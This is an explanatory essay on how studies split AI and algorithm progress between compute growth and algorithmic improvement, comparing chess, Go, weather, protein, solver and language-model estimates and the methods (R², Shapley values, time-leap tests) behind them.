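# Why the shares of compute and algorithms in AI progress differ across domains

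## What does it mean to divide progress between compute and algorithms?

Computer systems improve broadly in two ways: their builders give them more computation, or find methods that get more out of each calculation. More computation can come from using faster machines, buying more of them or running them for longer. A modern chess program beats one from 1990 partly because its processor works through far more positions per second, and partly because programmers have found better ways to judge positions and skip the pointless ones. Large language models, which write text and code, have also gained from both larger training runs and better training methods.

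Researchers have tried to estimate how much compute and algorithms each contribute to progress in individual fields, and they often report the result as percentages of the total improvement. The reliability of these percentages depends on the definitions used, and researchers often define the same terms differently.

### What counts as compute

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to produce or run a system. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one multiplication of two decimal numbers. Builders use training compute to produce a system, for example when they adjust the internal numbers of a neural network over millions of examples. The finished system uses run-time compute each time it answers a question, picks a move or solves a problem. A traditional chess engine needs little or no training, so nearly all of its compute is run-time compute. Studies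 of language models mostly count training compute.

People also use "compute" loosely for two things that determine the total: hardware speed, meaning how many operations a chip performs per second or per dollar, and spending, meaning how many chips someone pays for and for how long. The two have grown at very different rates. Between 2012 and 2018, the training compute of the largest AI experiments rose about 300,000-fold. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) attributes part of that rise to better hardware and a much larger part to bigger budgets and running more chips side by side. It bases the hardware part on Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a chip about every two years, which yields only an 11-fold gain over seven years.

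Progress measured in dollars can also differ from progress measured in operations. Hernandez and Brown found that the number of operations needed to reach one level of accuracy in recognising images fell tenfold, while entrants in a public contest cut the dollar cost of reaching that level by a factor of 184. The dollar figure also reflects cheaper chips, cheaper cloud rental and programmers who kept the chips busier.

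Even a single study may use different units for different fields. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) compared five fields, measuring computing power in chess as positions examined per second, in Go as billions of operations per second, and in protein structure prediction as processors multiplied by speed and by time. The first two are rates and the third is a total. The chess unit also counts some programming improvements as added computing power, because more efficient code lets the same machine examine more positions per second.

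### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress is improvement that lets a system reach the same performance with less compute. A new method that gets the same score with half the operations is twice as efficient. Researchers can seldom observe this directly across a whole field, so they usually measure how much compute grew, estimate how much improvement that growth should have produced, and attribute the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth that measured inputs don't explain.

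When the algorithmic share is calculated as whatever compute does not explain, it also includes every other factor that was not measured. In machine learning, the main such factor is data quality. A model trained on cleaner or better-chosen text reaches a given score with less compute, even if its algorithm is unchanged. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, argues that better data may explain most of the recent gains in language models and that "algorithmic progress" is therefore probably a misnomer. The term is still used, and in machine learning it often includes better data.

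To compare improvements of different kinds, researchers convert them into compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the conversion step by step:

1. Train a system the old way with an amount of compute C, and record its score.
2. Train one with the same compute and the new technique, and record the higher score.
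3. Estimate the amount of compute, C′, that the old way would need to reach that higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

If the old method would need five times the compute to match the new one, the gain is 5. Expressing gains as multiples of compute makes it possible to compare improvements that have no common unit, such as a few extra points on a mathematics test and a small drop in the error of predicting text.

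Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of the methods in use. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold rise in physical compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency over the same years to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies better hardware, larger investment and more efficient algorithms in the same way, and estimates that effective compute in AI grows roughly tenfold a year.

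### The simplest model

Why multiply? The reason lies in a regularity that turns up in many fields: each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points to performance. The simplest equation with this property is

performance = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is how much performance improves when compute is multiplied by a given factor, and b represents the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms raise b, which shifts the whole line up, so the same compute yields a higher score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this equation for language models, with a capability scale built from 38 tests. They estimated k from families of models, each trained by a single developer with the same recipe at different sizes, because the algorithms stay the same within a family.

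Suppose now that compute grows by a factor C while better algorithms raise b by some amount. The total improvement is k × log(C) plus the rise in b. Let A be the factor by which the old method's compute would have to grow to produce that same rise, so that the rise in b equals k × log(A). Then

improvement = k × log(C) + k × log(A) = k × log(A × C)

The two factors multiply as compute and add up as performance. The part of the improvement that belongs to algorithms, the algorithmic share, follows at once, because k cancels:

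algorithmic share = log(A) / (log(A) + log(C))

If compute in a field rose 1,000-fold and better algorithms were worth another 30-fold, effective compute rose 30,000-fold. In base-10 logarithms, compute contributes 3 and algorithms about 1.48, so the algorithmic share is 1.48 / 4.48, or about 33%. Every tenfold increase counts equally on this scale, whereas comparing 30 with 1,000 directly would make the algorithmic gain look negligible.

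In the same example, the algorithms' share also depends on how compute is defined. If the 1,000-fold rise came from chips that were 10 times faster and budgets that bought 100 times as many of them, comparing algorithms with faster chips alone gives algorithms a share of 1.48 / 2.48, or about 60%. Comparing the same algorithms with total operations gives 33%.

The formula also treats A as a single number, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found that some improvements help more when a developer uses more compute.

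### Would progress continue if compute stopped growing?

The share is useful mostly for estimating how fast progress would continue if compute stopped growing. Compute has grown because chips improved and companies spent more on them, and neither trend can continue at the same rate forever. If compute stood still while algorithms kept improving at their old pace, the field in the example would advance at a third of its former speed. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated that the best systems gained 0.55 units a year on their scale, and that algorithms alone would still have added about 0.3 with training compute held fixed, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.1 to 0.5. The share also matters for who can build capable systems, because algorithmic progress lets people with modest budgets reach a level that only the largest developers could afford a few years earlier.

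There is a serious objection to reading the share this way, which is that algorithmic research itself uses compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what follows if that is the main constraint. Their measure of performance is the length of the software tasks that an AI system can complete, judged by how long a person would need. In their model the growth rate of this measure is proportional to the growth rate of training compute plus the growth rate of A, much as in the simple model above. They then add an equation for A itself. New algorithms come from experiments, experiments need compute, and ideas get harder to find as a field matures. In the long run this gives

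growth rate of A = (λ / β) × growth rate of experimental compute

where λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up discovery, and β how quickly further ideas become harder to find. If the growth of compute halves, the growth of A halves too, and so does overall progress. If compute stops growing altogether, algorithmic progress dwindles. An algorithmic share of 33% could then be a perfectly accurate account of the past and still a bad guide to what would survive a halt.

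How much weight this deserves depends on whether compute or people limit research. Whitfill and colleagues call their assumption contestable. In a variant that also counts researchers' labour, algorithms keep improving as long as that labour keeps growing, even if the stock of machines is fixed. Still, a share only describes how progress is divided, so forecasting from it requires a further claim about where new algorithms come from.

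### Four ways to find a share

Total compute is fairly easy to count when developers publish what they used. Its effect is harder to separate from that of algorithms, because compute has usually grown as algorithms improved. Researchers have tried four main ways to separate the two.

The first method is regression across past systems. Thompson and colleagues collected historical programs in each field, plotted performance against the logarithm of computing power and fitted a straight line. They took R², the fraction of the variation in performance that the line accounts for, as the share due to computing power, and attributed the rest to everything else, including algorithms. The method needs only historical records, but R² is a different quantity from the share defined above. If every 1,000-fold rise in compute had come with a 30-fold gain from algorithms, all the points would fall exactly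 on a line and R² would be 100%. Algorithms would then be assigned a share of 0%, whereas the formula gives them 33%. Thompson and colleagues partly allow for this by saying that their figure for computing power implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to harness it.

A fitted scaling law can give algorithms their own term. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) fitted an equation that predicts an image classifier's accuracy from its compute, data and year of publication. The effect of the year, with compute and data held equal, is the measure of algorithmic progress. Because the equation is nonlinear, the contributions don't simply add up, and the credit given to each factor depends on which one changes first. Suppose an old system scores 50, and would score 70 with more compute, 65 with better algorithms, and 75 with both. If compute changes first,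 it accounts for 20 points and algorithms for 5. If algorithms change first, they account for 15 points and compute for 10. Shapley values, a method from game theory, average over every possible order, which here gives compute 15 points and algorithms 10, so the algorithms' share is 40%. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used both Shapley values and the simpler comparison of logarithms to divide progress in language models.

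Where old software still runs, researchers can use a time-leap test. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tried it on SAT solvers, programs that decide whether any combination of true and false values can satisfy a long logical formula. They ran solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer and solvers dating from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer, gave each 15 minutes per problem, and counted how many of 200 problems each solved. If the new solvers on the old computer solve more problems, algorithms have contributed more. This test comes closer than any regression to isolating the two causes, but it doesn't fully separate them, because engineers write programs to exploit new hardware, and Fichte and colleagues had to leave out some of the larger modern problems that the 1999 computer could not have handled.

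The fourth approach keeps the old score fixed and rebuilds newer methods to reach it. Hernandez and Brown took AlexNet, the neural network whose success in 2012 set off the wave of interest in such systems, and trained its successors only until they matched its accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The fall in the number of operations gives A directly, but calculating a share also requires a separate estimate of the growth of compute. Erdil and Besiroglu object that the result depends heavily on the score chosen. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, they argue, which makes algorithms look unimportant, while a hard target may be out of reach even with vastly more compute. Hernandez and Brown think their method understates algorithmic progress because it leaves out the work needed to reach the score for the first time.

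Researchers have applied these methods to many fields and reached different answers. Erdil and Besiroglu summarise earlier work which found that hardware mattered about twice as much as software in the history of computer chess, that the two contributed about equally in solving logical formulas, and that algorithms contributed more than hardware in one important class of industrial planning problems. Results from other fields widen the range further. Chess, proteins and language may really differ in how far better algorithms can substitute for compute. But the studies also differ in what they count as compute, which of the four methods they use and which scores they track, so some of the disagreement may come from how progress was measured.

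## How far apart are the published shares, and do they measure the same thing?

Published estimates of the algorithmic share range from about 5% for some periods of language-model history to 70% for some periods of image classification. Two studies cover several fields. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, compared the gains from better algorithms with the gains from faster hardware, and Thompson and colleagues measured how closely performance follows computing power. The other figures in the table come from studies of single fields. For example, Koch and colleagues (2022) compared old and new software for linear programming, which finds the best plan within a set of limits, and for mixed-integer programming, a harder version in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Ho and colleagues summarise that comparison alongside their own work on language models.

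| Field | Period | Measure of performance | Method | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six areas of algorithms | Varies, up to 2013 | Varies | Total progress minus estimated hardware gains | Algorithmic gains 50–100% as large as hardware gains | Grace |
| Chess | 1957–2019 | Elo rating | Regression, R² | Computing power accounts for 88% of variation | Thompson and colleagues |
| Go | From 1990 | Elo rating | Regression, R² | 49% of variation | Thompson and colleagues |
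| Weather forecasting | 1972–2017 | Temperature error | Regression, R² | 73–94% of variation | Thompson and colleagues |
| Protein structure | 2015–2021 | GDT_TS | Regression, R² | 87% of variation | Thompson and colleagues |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 1999–2020 | Drilling success rate | Regression, R² | 85% of variation | Thompson and colleagues |
| Language models | 2014–2023 | Perplexity | Comparison of logarithms | Algorithms 22,000-fold, compute about 1,000,000-fold | Ho and colleagues |
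| Language models | 2012–2023 | Perplexity | Shapley values | Algorithms 5–40% | Ho and colleagues |
| Image classification | Up to 2022 | Accuracy on ImageNet | Shapley values | Algorithms 25–70% | Erdil and Besiroglu |
| Logical formulas (SAT) | 1999–2019 | Problems solved in 15 minutes | Time-leap test | About equal | Fichte and colleagues |
| Linear programming | 2001–2020 | Solving time | Old and new solvers compared | Algorithms 9-fold, hardware 20-fold | Koch and colleagues |
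| Mixed-integer programming | 2001–2020 | Solving time | Old and new solvers compared | Algorithms 50-fold, hardware 20-fold | Koch and colleagues |

The results column mixes different quantities. Grace's figure is a ratio of two gains, the regression figures are fractions of variation, and the solver comparison gives two speed-ups. Only some of these can be converted into a common share.

### Grace's six areas

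Grace looked at SAT solvers, game playing, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, industrial planning and machine learning. She estimated algorithmic progress in each field by subtracting the part that faster hardware should have produced from the total. Researchers often didn't record which machines they had used, so Grace generally assumed that they had up-to-date hardware and that it improved at the usual rate. The headline range runs from algorithmic gains half as large as hardware gains to equal gains, which corresponds to an algorithmic share of between 33% (0.5 / 1.5) and 50%.

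The evidence behind that range is uneven. The best chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, but sources disagreed about how many points an unchanged program gained from a faster machine. A 1970s experiment with the chess machine Belle found that each extra level of look-ahead, which takes roughly six times the speed, added about 200 points, though the gain was smaller for programs rated above 2,000. Later rating lists suggested that doubling the number of processors added 30 to 60 points, and chess forums estimated that doubling processor speed added 60. If speed doubles every two years, hardware accounts for 30 of the 50 points a year at 60 points per doubling, or 15 at 30 points per doubling. Grace called the estimates very noisy but consistent with hardware providing about half of the improvement.

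Even a sudden jump in ratings can be hard to attribute. Ratings on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list jumped at the end of 2008, when the association switched to faster computers and a much stronger engine, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Grace could separate the two causes only because other lists had kept the same hardware and still showed a large jump. The Swedish jump was about 120 points larger than theirs, which matches the average gain that programs on the Swedish list got from the new computers.

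Grace again judged that hardware had provided about half of the progress in Go and physics simulations, although the physics figures came from a report promoting such simulations. Grace gave no split for some other areas, including factoring and machine learning. The largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the computing time spent on the records grew ten-thousand-fold over two decades, and Grace couldn't tell how much of the progress was due to hardware. The machine-learning data mostly showed accuracy over time. Mixed-integer solvers doubled in speed every year, about twice the pace of Moore's law, which puts the algorithmic share near two-thirds and outside the headline range. Grace described the work as a collection of first glances, and AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the 50 to 100% figure "with low confidence".

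### Computing power in five fields

The slope of each line that Thompson and colleagues fitted is the average change in performance that accompanies ten times as much computing power.

| Field | Observations | Change per tenfold rise in computing power | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | +242 Elo | 0.88 |
| Go | 104 | +246 Elo | 0.49 |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | 22 | −0.33 °F of error | 0.94 |
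| Weather, 7 days ahead | 18 | −0.30 °F of error | 0.73 |
| Protein structure | 5 | +6.69 GDT_TS points | 0.87 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | +43 percentage points of drilling success | 0.85 |

The chess data run from Alex Bernstein's program of 1957 to the engine Komodo 13.1 in 2019. Ratings up to 2006 come from games against people, and later ones from the World Computer Chess Championship, where programs play each other. The weather data cover temperature forecasts by the US weather agency NOAA. Computing power is measured as the capacity of NOAA's whole computer system, because nobody had recorded how much each forecast used.

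The protein and oil results rest on much less data. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers from CASP, the blind competition in structure prediction, and found usable figures for computing power for only five systems. They had to estimate one of these, assuming that DeepMind's first AlphaFold used four times the compute of a different program. The oil regression was meant to cover four companies, but ExxonMobil and Total had too few data points, and Chevron's success rate jumped between 0 and 100% so often that the researchers distrusted it. Only BP remained in the regression.

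### Variance explained is not a share of progress

According to the paper's abstract, computing power explains 49 to 94% of "performance improvements", and MIT News repeated the claim in much the same words. Those percentages are the R² values. The share of the yearly improvement that came with extra computing power is instead the slope times the yearly growth in computing power, divided by the yearly improvement.

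In chess, computing power grew by 0.14 orders of magnitude (38%) a year, and each order of magnitude came with a gain of 242 Elo points. That corresponds to about 34 points a year (0.14 × 242). The programs improved by 37.6 points a year, so computing power's share of the improvement is 90%, almost the same as the R² of 88%.

In Go, computing power grew by about 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. At 246 Elo points per order of magnitude, that gives about 74 of the 84 points gained each year, a share of 88%, although R² is only 49%. (The periods don't match exactly, because the Elo trend starts in the 1970s and the data on computing power start in 1990.) The shares for chess and Go are therefore nearly identical, even though computing power seems to matter far more in chess when judged by R².

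The reason is that Go programs were more scattered around the fitted line, typically missing it by about 400 Elo points, against 180 in chess. If every leading Go program had a rival on the same hardware that was 600 points weaker, adding the rivals to the data would leave the slope and the yearly trend unchanged. But R² would fall, because programs with equal computing power would now differ widely in strength. A low R² can therefore come from differences in strength among the programs, whatever drove progress overall.

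Compute's share of progress in three-day temperature forecasts is similar to its share in chess. The forecasts' average error fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, or about 0.062 °F a year. Computing power grew by 0.18 orders of magnitude a year. At 0.33 °F per order of magnitude, that growth accounts for 0.059 °F a year, about 95% of the improvement.

Oil exploration shows that a high R² can differ greatly from a share of progress. BP's computing power grew by 0.23 orders of magnitude a year. At 43 percentage points of drilling success per order of magnitude, that growth added about 10 points a year. But as the easy sites ran out, the success rate at a given level of computing fell by 14 points a year. On these figures, there was no net progress to divide into shares. Thompson and colleagues removed that downward trend before calculating the R² of 85%, and they note that it covers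 only the remaining variation.

### What a slope across programs measures

The 90% for chess still doesn't isolate the effect of faster computers, because the fitted line compares different programs, and the programs that ran on faster machines were also newer. In the simple model, where k is the effect of compute and b the quality of the algorithms, if b rises by g points with each tenfold increase in compute, the fitted slope is k + g. A hardware effect of 150 Elo points and an algorithmic gain of 92 would therefore produce the same slope as a hardware effect of 242 and no algorithmic progress. In the first case, compute accounts for 0.14 × 150, or 21 of the 37.6 points a year, which is 56%.

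An older study of chess found that the rating of the best programs rose by 200 points for each extra level of search that better hardware allowed between 1978 and 1989. The study treated those 200 points as the value of a level. Grace objected that this estimate would be right only if software had barely improved in those 11 years, which seemed implausible.

Thompson and colleagues defend the causal reading on two grounds. First, engineers in these fields test whether more computing helps before they pay for it. For example, NOAA can let a calculation that must normally finish in one hour run for two, to see what a machine twice as fast would achieve, and the results inform funding decisions. Second, the owners of these systems have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them, when they could have bought newer hardware and kept costs flat. They concede that the spending argument is weaker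 for chess after 1997, because spending on chess computers then fell.

Both arguments support the claim that computing power improves results, but they don't establish that the effect is as large as the fitted slope, which the share depends on. A statistical check in the paper's appendix addresses the size of the effect more directly. It compares changes in performance with changes in computing power between successive observations, so that two trends can't appear related merely because both rise over time. The chess slope then drops from 242 to 93, with an R² of 0.03, and is significant only at the 10% level. The Go slope drops to 209, and the slope for three-day forecasts to 0.21. With these slopes, compute accounts for about 35% of the progress in chess, 74% in Go and 62% in three-day forecasts. These shares may be too low, because the check misses any benefit that programmers needed time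 to get from a new machine. The plausible range for chess is still very wide.

The protein data contain a more direct comparison. Rosetta@home, a project that runs on volunteers' idle computers, tested a single method with increasing amounts of compute. On the hardest targets, the kind used in the five-system regression, ten times more compute added 0.3 GDT_TS points (0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 6.69 across the five systems. The accompanying text gives the gain as 3%, which doesn't match the fitted coefficient but would still be less than half the cross-system figure. Rosetta@home used the extra compute only to generate more candidate structures, so the experiment didn't test other uses, such as training a larger network. But it suggests that most of the 6.69 points came from what the newer systems did with their compute.

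Ho and colleagues added the year of publication to their equation for language models, which removes the part of this problem that comes from shared trends. Part of it remains, because developers working in the same year differ in resources and skill. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) compared the fitted effect of training data with experiments that kept the algorithm fixed. The fitted effect looked too small, which makes the estimated rate of algorithmic progress too high, by a factor of about nine on a first pass. Dividing the rate by nine would reduce the 22,000-fold gain in the table to a threefold one, and the algorithmic share from 42% to about 7%. The error can therefore go in either direction, since the chess regression probably overstates the contribution of compute and the language-model fit may understate it.

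### Converting scores into compute

Even a clean estimate of the effect of compute depends on how a field measures performance. Solving time is the simplest measure. On a fixed machine, a program that finishes in a tenth of the time has used about a tenth of the operations, so the speed-up is the compute-equivalent gain. This measure is harder to use when the old program never finishes. Grace left such problems out of the average speed-ups, which avoids infinite values but also discards some of the largest improvements.

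Elo has no upper limit and is logarithmic in the odds. A lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected score of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 points to 100 to 1. Each doubling of hardware speed adds a similar number of points over much of the range, so a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits fairly well. In experiments that Grace collected, unchanged Go programs gained around 100 points per doubling in the middle of the range, or about 330 per tenfold increase, compared with the 246 per tenfold that Thompson and colleagues found across different programs. But ratings also depend on the opponents. The experiments rated programs against other programs, while Thompson and colleagues' regression used games against people, so a point may not represent the same difference in skill in both.

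Accuracy and GDT_TS both have a maximum of 100. Going from 50% to 55% accuracy removes a tenth of the errors, while going from 90% to 95% removes half. The shares credited to compute and algorithms can therefore depend on whether progress is measured in points or in errors removed. Grace gives the example of machine translation, where progress in percentage accuracy seemed to have slowed, even though a point gained near 90% probably improves a system's usefulness more than a point gained near 30%.

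Perplexity has a floor instead of a ceiling, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Its logarithm is the loss, the quantity developers try to reduce in training. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the gap between the loss and its floor by a roughly constant fraction, so the loss doesn't fall in equal steps. The floor's value is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted a floor of 1.9 before fitting their curves, while Ho and colleagues left it out of their preferred equation because their data wasn't enough to estimate it precisely.

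All these scales run into trouble when extra compute barely helps the old method. If a new method scores Δ points higher and the old method gains k points from each tenfold rise in compute, then

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(Δ / k)

If a new protein system scores 30 GDT_TS points above an old one, the cross-system slope of 6.69 implies a gain of 10^4.5, or about 30,000. For the same 30 points, the Rosetta@home slope of 0.3 implies a gain of 10^100, which would require more operations than any computer could ever perform. If the old method levels off below the new score, no amount of compute will close the gap, so the gain is infinite and the algorithmic share is 100%, however much compute grew in the meantime. A very large gain may therefore mean only that the old method had stopped improving with more compute.

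### How the target changes the share

A made-up example illustrates Erdil and Besiroglu's objection that the gain depends on the chosen score. In one field, the old method scores 10 × log(compute), using base-10 logarithms, and the new method scores 20 × log(compute) − 20. Both score 20 at 100 units of compute. Above that, the new method scores higher because it gains twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute. Over the period studied, the field switches to the new method and increases its compute 1,000-fold, from 100 units to 100,000, which raises its best score from 20 to 80.

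| Target score | Compute the old method needs | Compute the new method needs | Compute-equivalent gain | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 25% |
| 60 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 40% |
| 80 | 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

Every row describes the same history, but a researcher who tracks an easy benchmark would report that compute accounted for three-quarters of the progress, and one who tracks the hardest score would report an even split between compute and algorithms. The shares also depend on the method of attribution. With 100,000 units of compute, the old method would have scored 50. With 100 units, the new method would have scored 20, no better than the old one. Shapley values then give compute 45 of the 60 points gained and algorithms 15, an algorithmic share of 25%, compared with 50% from the comparison of logarithms at the final score.

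*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms multiply capability only up to a limit set by the amount of training compute. Each new algorithm looks valuable while compute keeps growing, but progress stops when compute stops growing. No single percentage describes such a history well, because most of the improvement needed both more compute and better algorithms.

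Real cases show the same pattern. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it displaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easier loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. In their work on a common capability scale, Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate might hide such an effect, since it assumes that new methods raise the line without making it steeper.

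The algorithmic share for SAT solvers also varies with how long a problem took at first. In the competitions that Grace studied, solving times fell by about 9% a year for problems that initially took less than a second, and by 24% a year for those that initially took over 100 seconds. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, those rates imply algorithmic shares of about 21% and 44%. Chance may account for some of the gap, because a problem that happened to run slowly in the first contest would tend to look faster in the next.

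### Which comparisons survive

R² can't be compared with the other figures or used to rank fields by how much they depend on compute. The 49% for Go and the 94% for weather forecasts reflect differences in scatter as well as in progress. Grace's figures also don't contradict those of Thompson and colleagues, although Grace's study attributes up to half of the progress in chess to algorithms and Thompson and colleagues' study appears to leave 12% for them.

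Results that state a compute-equivalent gain are easier to compare, provided they measure algorithms against the same thing. For linear programming, a 9-fold gain from algorithms and a 20-fold gain from hardware give an algorithmic share of 42%. For language models, gains of 22,000-fold from algorithms and 1,000,000-fold from compute give the same share. But the linear-programming share compares algorithms with faster machines, while the language-model share compares them with all the extra compute that developers used, including what they got by spending more. A like-for-like comparison also needs a hardware figure for the learning fields. Moore's law would have made hardware about 23 times better over the nine years of the language-model estimate. For image classification, Hernandez and Brown give figures for both hardware and total compute.

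| Field | Algorithmic share, against hardware alone | Algorithmic share, against total compute |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 42% | No figure |
| Mixed-integer programming | 57% | No figure |
| Image classification | 61% | 20% |
| Language models | 76% | 42% |

Compared with hardware alone, algorithms have contributed more in the two learning fields than in the two planning problems. Enormous growth in budgets is a major reason the algorithmic shares quoted for machine learning are low. The table is approximate because every gain in it depends on the target chosen.

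Comparisons within a single study are more reliable because the method and the hardware figure stay the same. For example, algorithms clearly helped mixed-integer programming more than linear programming between 2001 and 2020. It is also reasonable to compare rates of algorithmic progress that come from similar equations. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every nine months in image classification and about every eight months in language modelling, but the uncertainty in the language modelling estimate (4.5 to 14.3 months) is too wide to distinguish the two rates.

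Small differences between fields mean little, because estimates for a single field can be just as far apart. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates algorithmic progress in language models at about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. Epoch AI's best guess, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is tenfold a year, which includes better data and the training that follows a model's initial training on text. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so the algorithmic share is 25% at the first rate and 62% at the second.

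## How much of the progress in language models came from algorithms?

Published rates of algorithmic progress in language models imply that algorithms account for about a quarter to about two-thirds of overall progress. The low figures come from small, controlled experiments on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The high figures come from comparing finished models on broad tests of ability. Most of the debate starts from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues.

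### The estimate from 231 models

Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models and kept the 231 whose size, amount of training data and date they knew. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and their training compute spans more than eight orders of magnitude. Each had a perplexity score on Wikipedia text or on the Penn Treebank, an older standard text collection.

The analysis starts from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data:

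L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. E is the loss that no model can go below. A, B, α and β are constants, and this A is unrelated to the compute-equivalent gain. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from limited data.

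Ho and colleagues then assumed that better algorithms act like extra parameters and extra data, and that this bonus grows by a constant percentage each year. They replaced N and D with effective values:

N_eff = N × e^(a × years)

D_eff = D × e^(b × years)

Fitting the equation to the 231 models gives a and b. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

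The fit gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about 2.7-fold a year. Ho and colleagues tried around 90 variants of the equation, and the ten that best predicted unseen results gave a median of 7.8 months, with a range of 1.5 to 17.6. The version they presented at the NeurIPS conference also gives a wide range, 2 to 22 months at 90% confidence.

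Extrapolating this rate from 2014 to 2023 gives the 22,000-fold gain, and comparing that gain with a million-fold rise in compute gives the 42% share. Nobody observed a gain that large, and Ho and colleagues point out that no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold one.

Their other attribution uses Shapley values, and it gives algorithms less credit in later years.

| Older system | Newer system | Algorithmic share of the improvement |
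|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 7% |

Ho and colleagues think the share of progress from algorithms probably fell because developers began to increase compute much faster. They tested for a slowdown in algorithmic progress after 2018 and found none; if anything, the rate rose slightly. Their figures also count better training text as algorithmic progress. Better text may account for most of that progress, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025).

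### Differences between developers

In the equation, all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* explains how this can make the estimated rate of algorithmic progress too low. If the developers with the best methods also collect the most data, their low losses come partly from the data and partly from methods that nobody has recorded, but the regression attributes the whole effect to the data. It therefore overestimates the effect of data and attributes too little of the improvement to the passage of time, which is its measure of algorithmic progress.

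The regression could also overestimate the rate of progress. A developer with much better methods may be able to release a leading model with modest amounts of data, and so have no reason to collect more. Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression gave 16.5% when hidden quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5.

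Whitfill's rough ninefold correction, which would cut the algorithmic share to about 7%, depends on the exponent β, which is around 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit and around 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithm fixed. Some of that gap could arise without any bias. Ho and colleagues' preferred equation omits the floor E, the part of the loss that can't be reduced. If there is such a floor, any improvement lowers the total loss by a smaller percentage. For example, if only a third of a model's loss lies above the floor, a true exponent of 0.37 will look like about 0.12. The yearly effect of better algorithms shrinks by the same factor, so the rate of progress, which is the ratio of the two, barely changes. Ho and colleagues found that including a floor made little difference to their doubling time. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass, and it is probably too large.

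Developers differ greatly in how much compute they need to reach a given capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that methods specific to each developer change this amount by a factor of up to 61. Over the period studied, the improvement shared by all developers was 7.5-fold, while the compute of leading models grew nearly 5,000-fold. The logarithmic formula puts the algorithmic share at 19% based on these two figures.

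### Why small experiments find so little

A regression can't show which inventions produced the gain. To find out, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, with 3.6 million parameters, and undid one improvement at a time, a method called ablation. For each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

Most of the gains were small. The largest, 1.87-fold, came from moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a manageable range. A newer way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain, and the choice between common learning-rate schedules made a difference of less than 5%. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes made since 2017 gives 3.55-fold, but when Gundlach and colleagues undid all four at once, the difference was only 1.33-fold. The total gain from all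 the changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, was 7.9-fold.

Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parts for each token) brings the total to about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000-fold is about 290 times larger.

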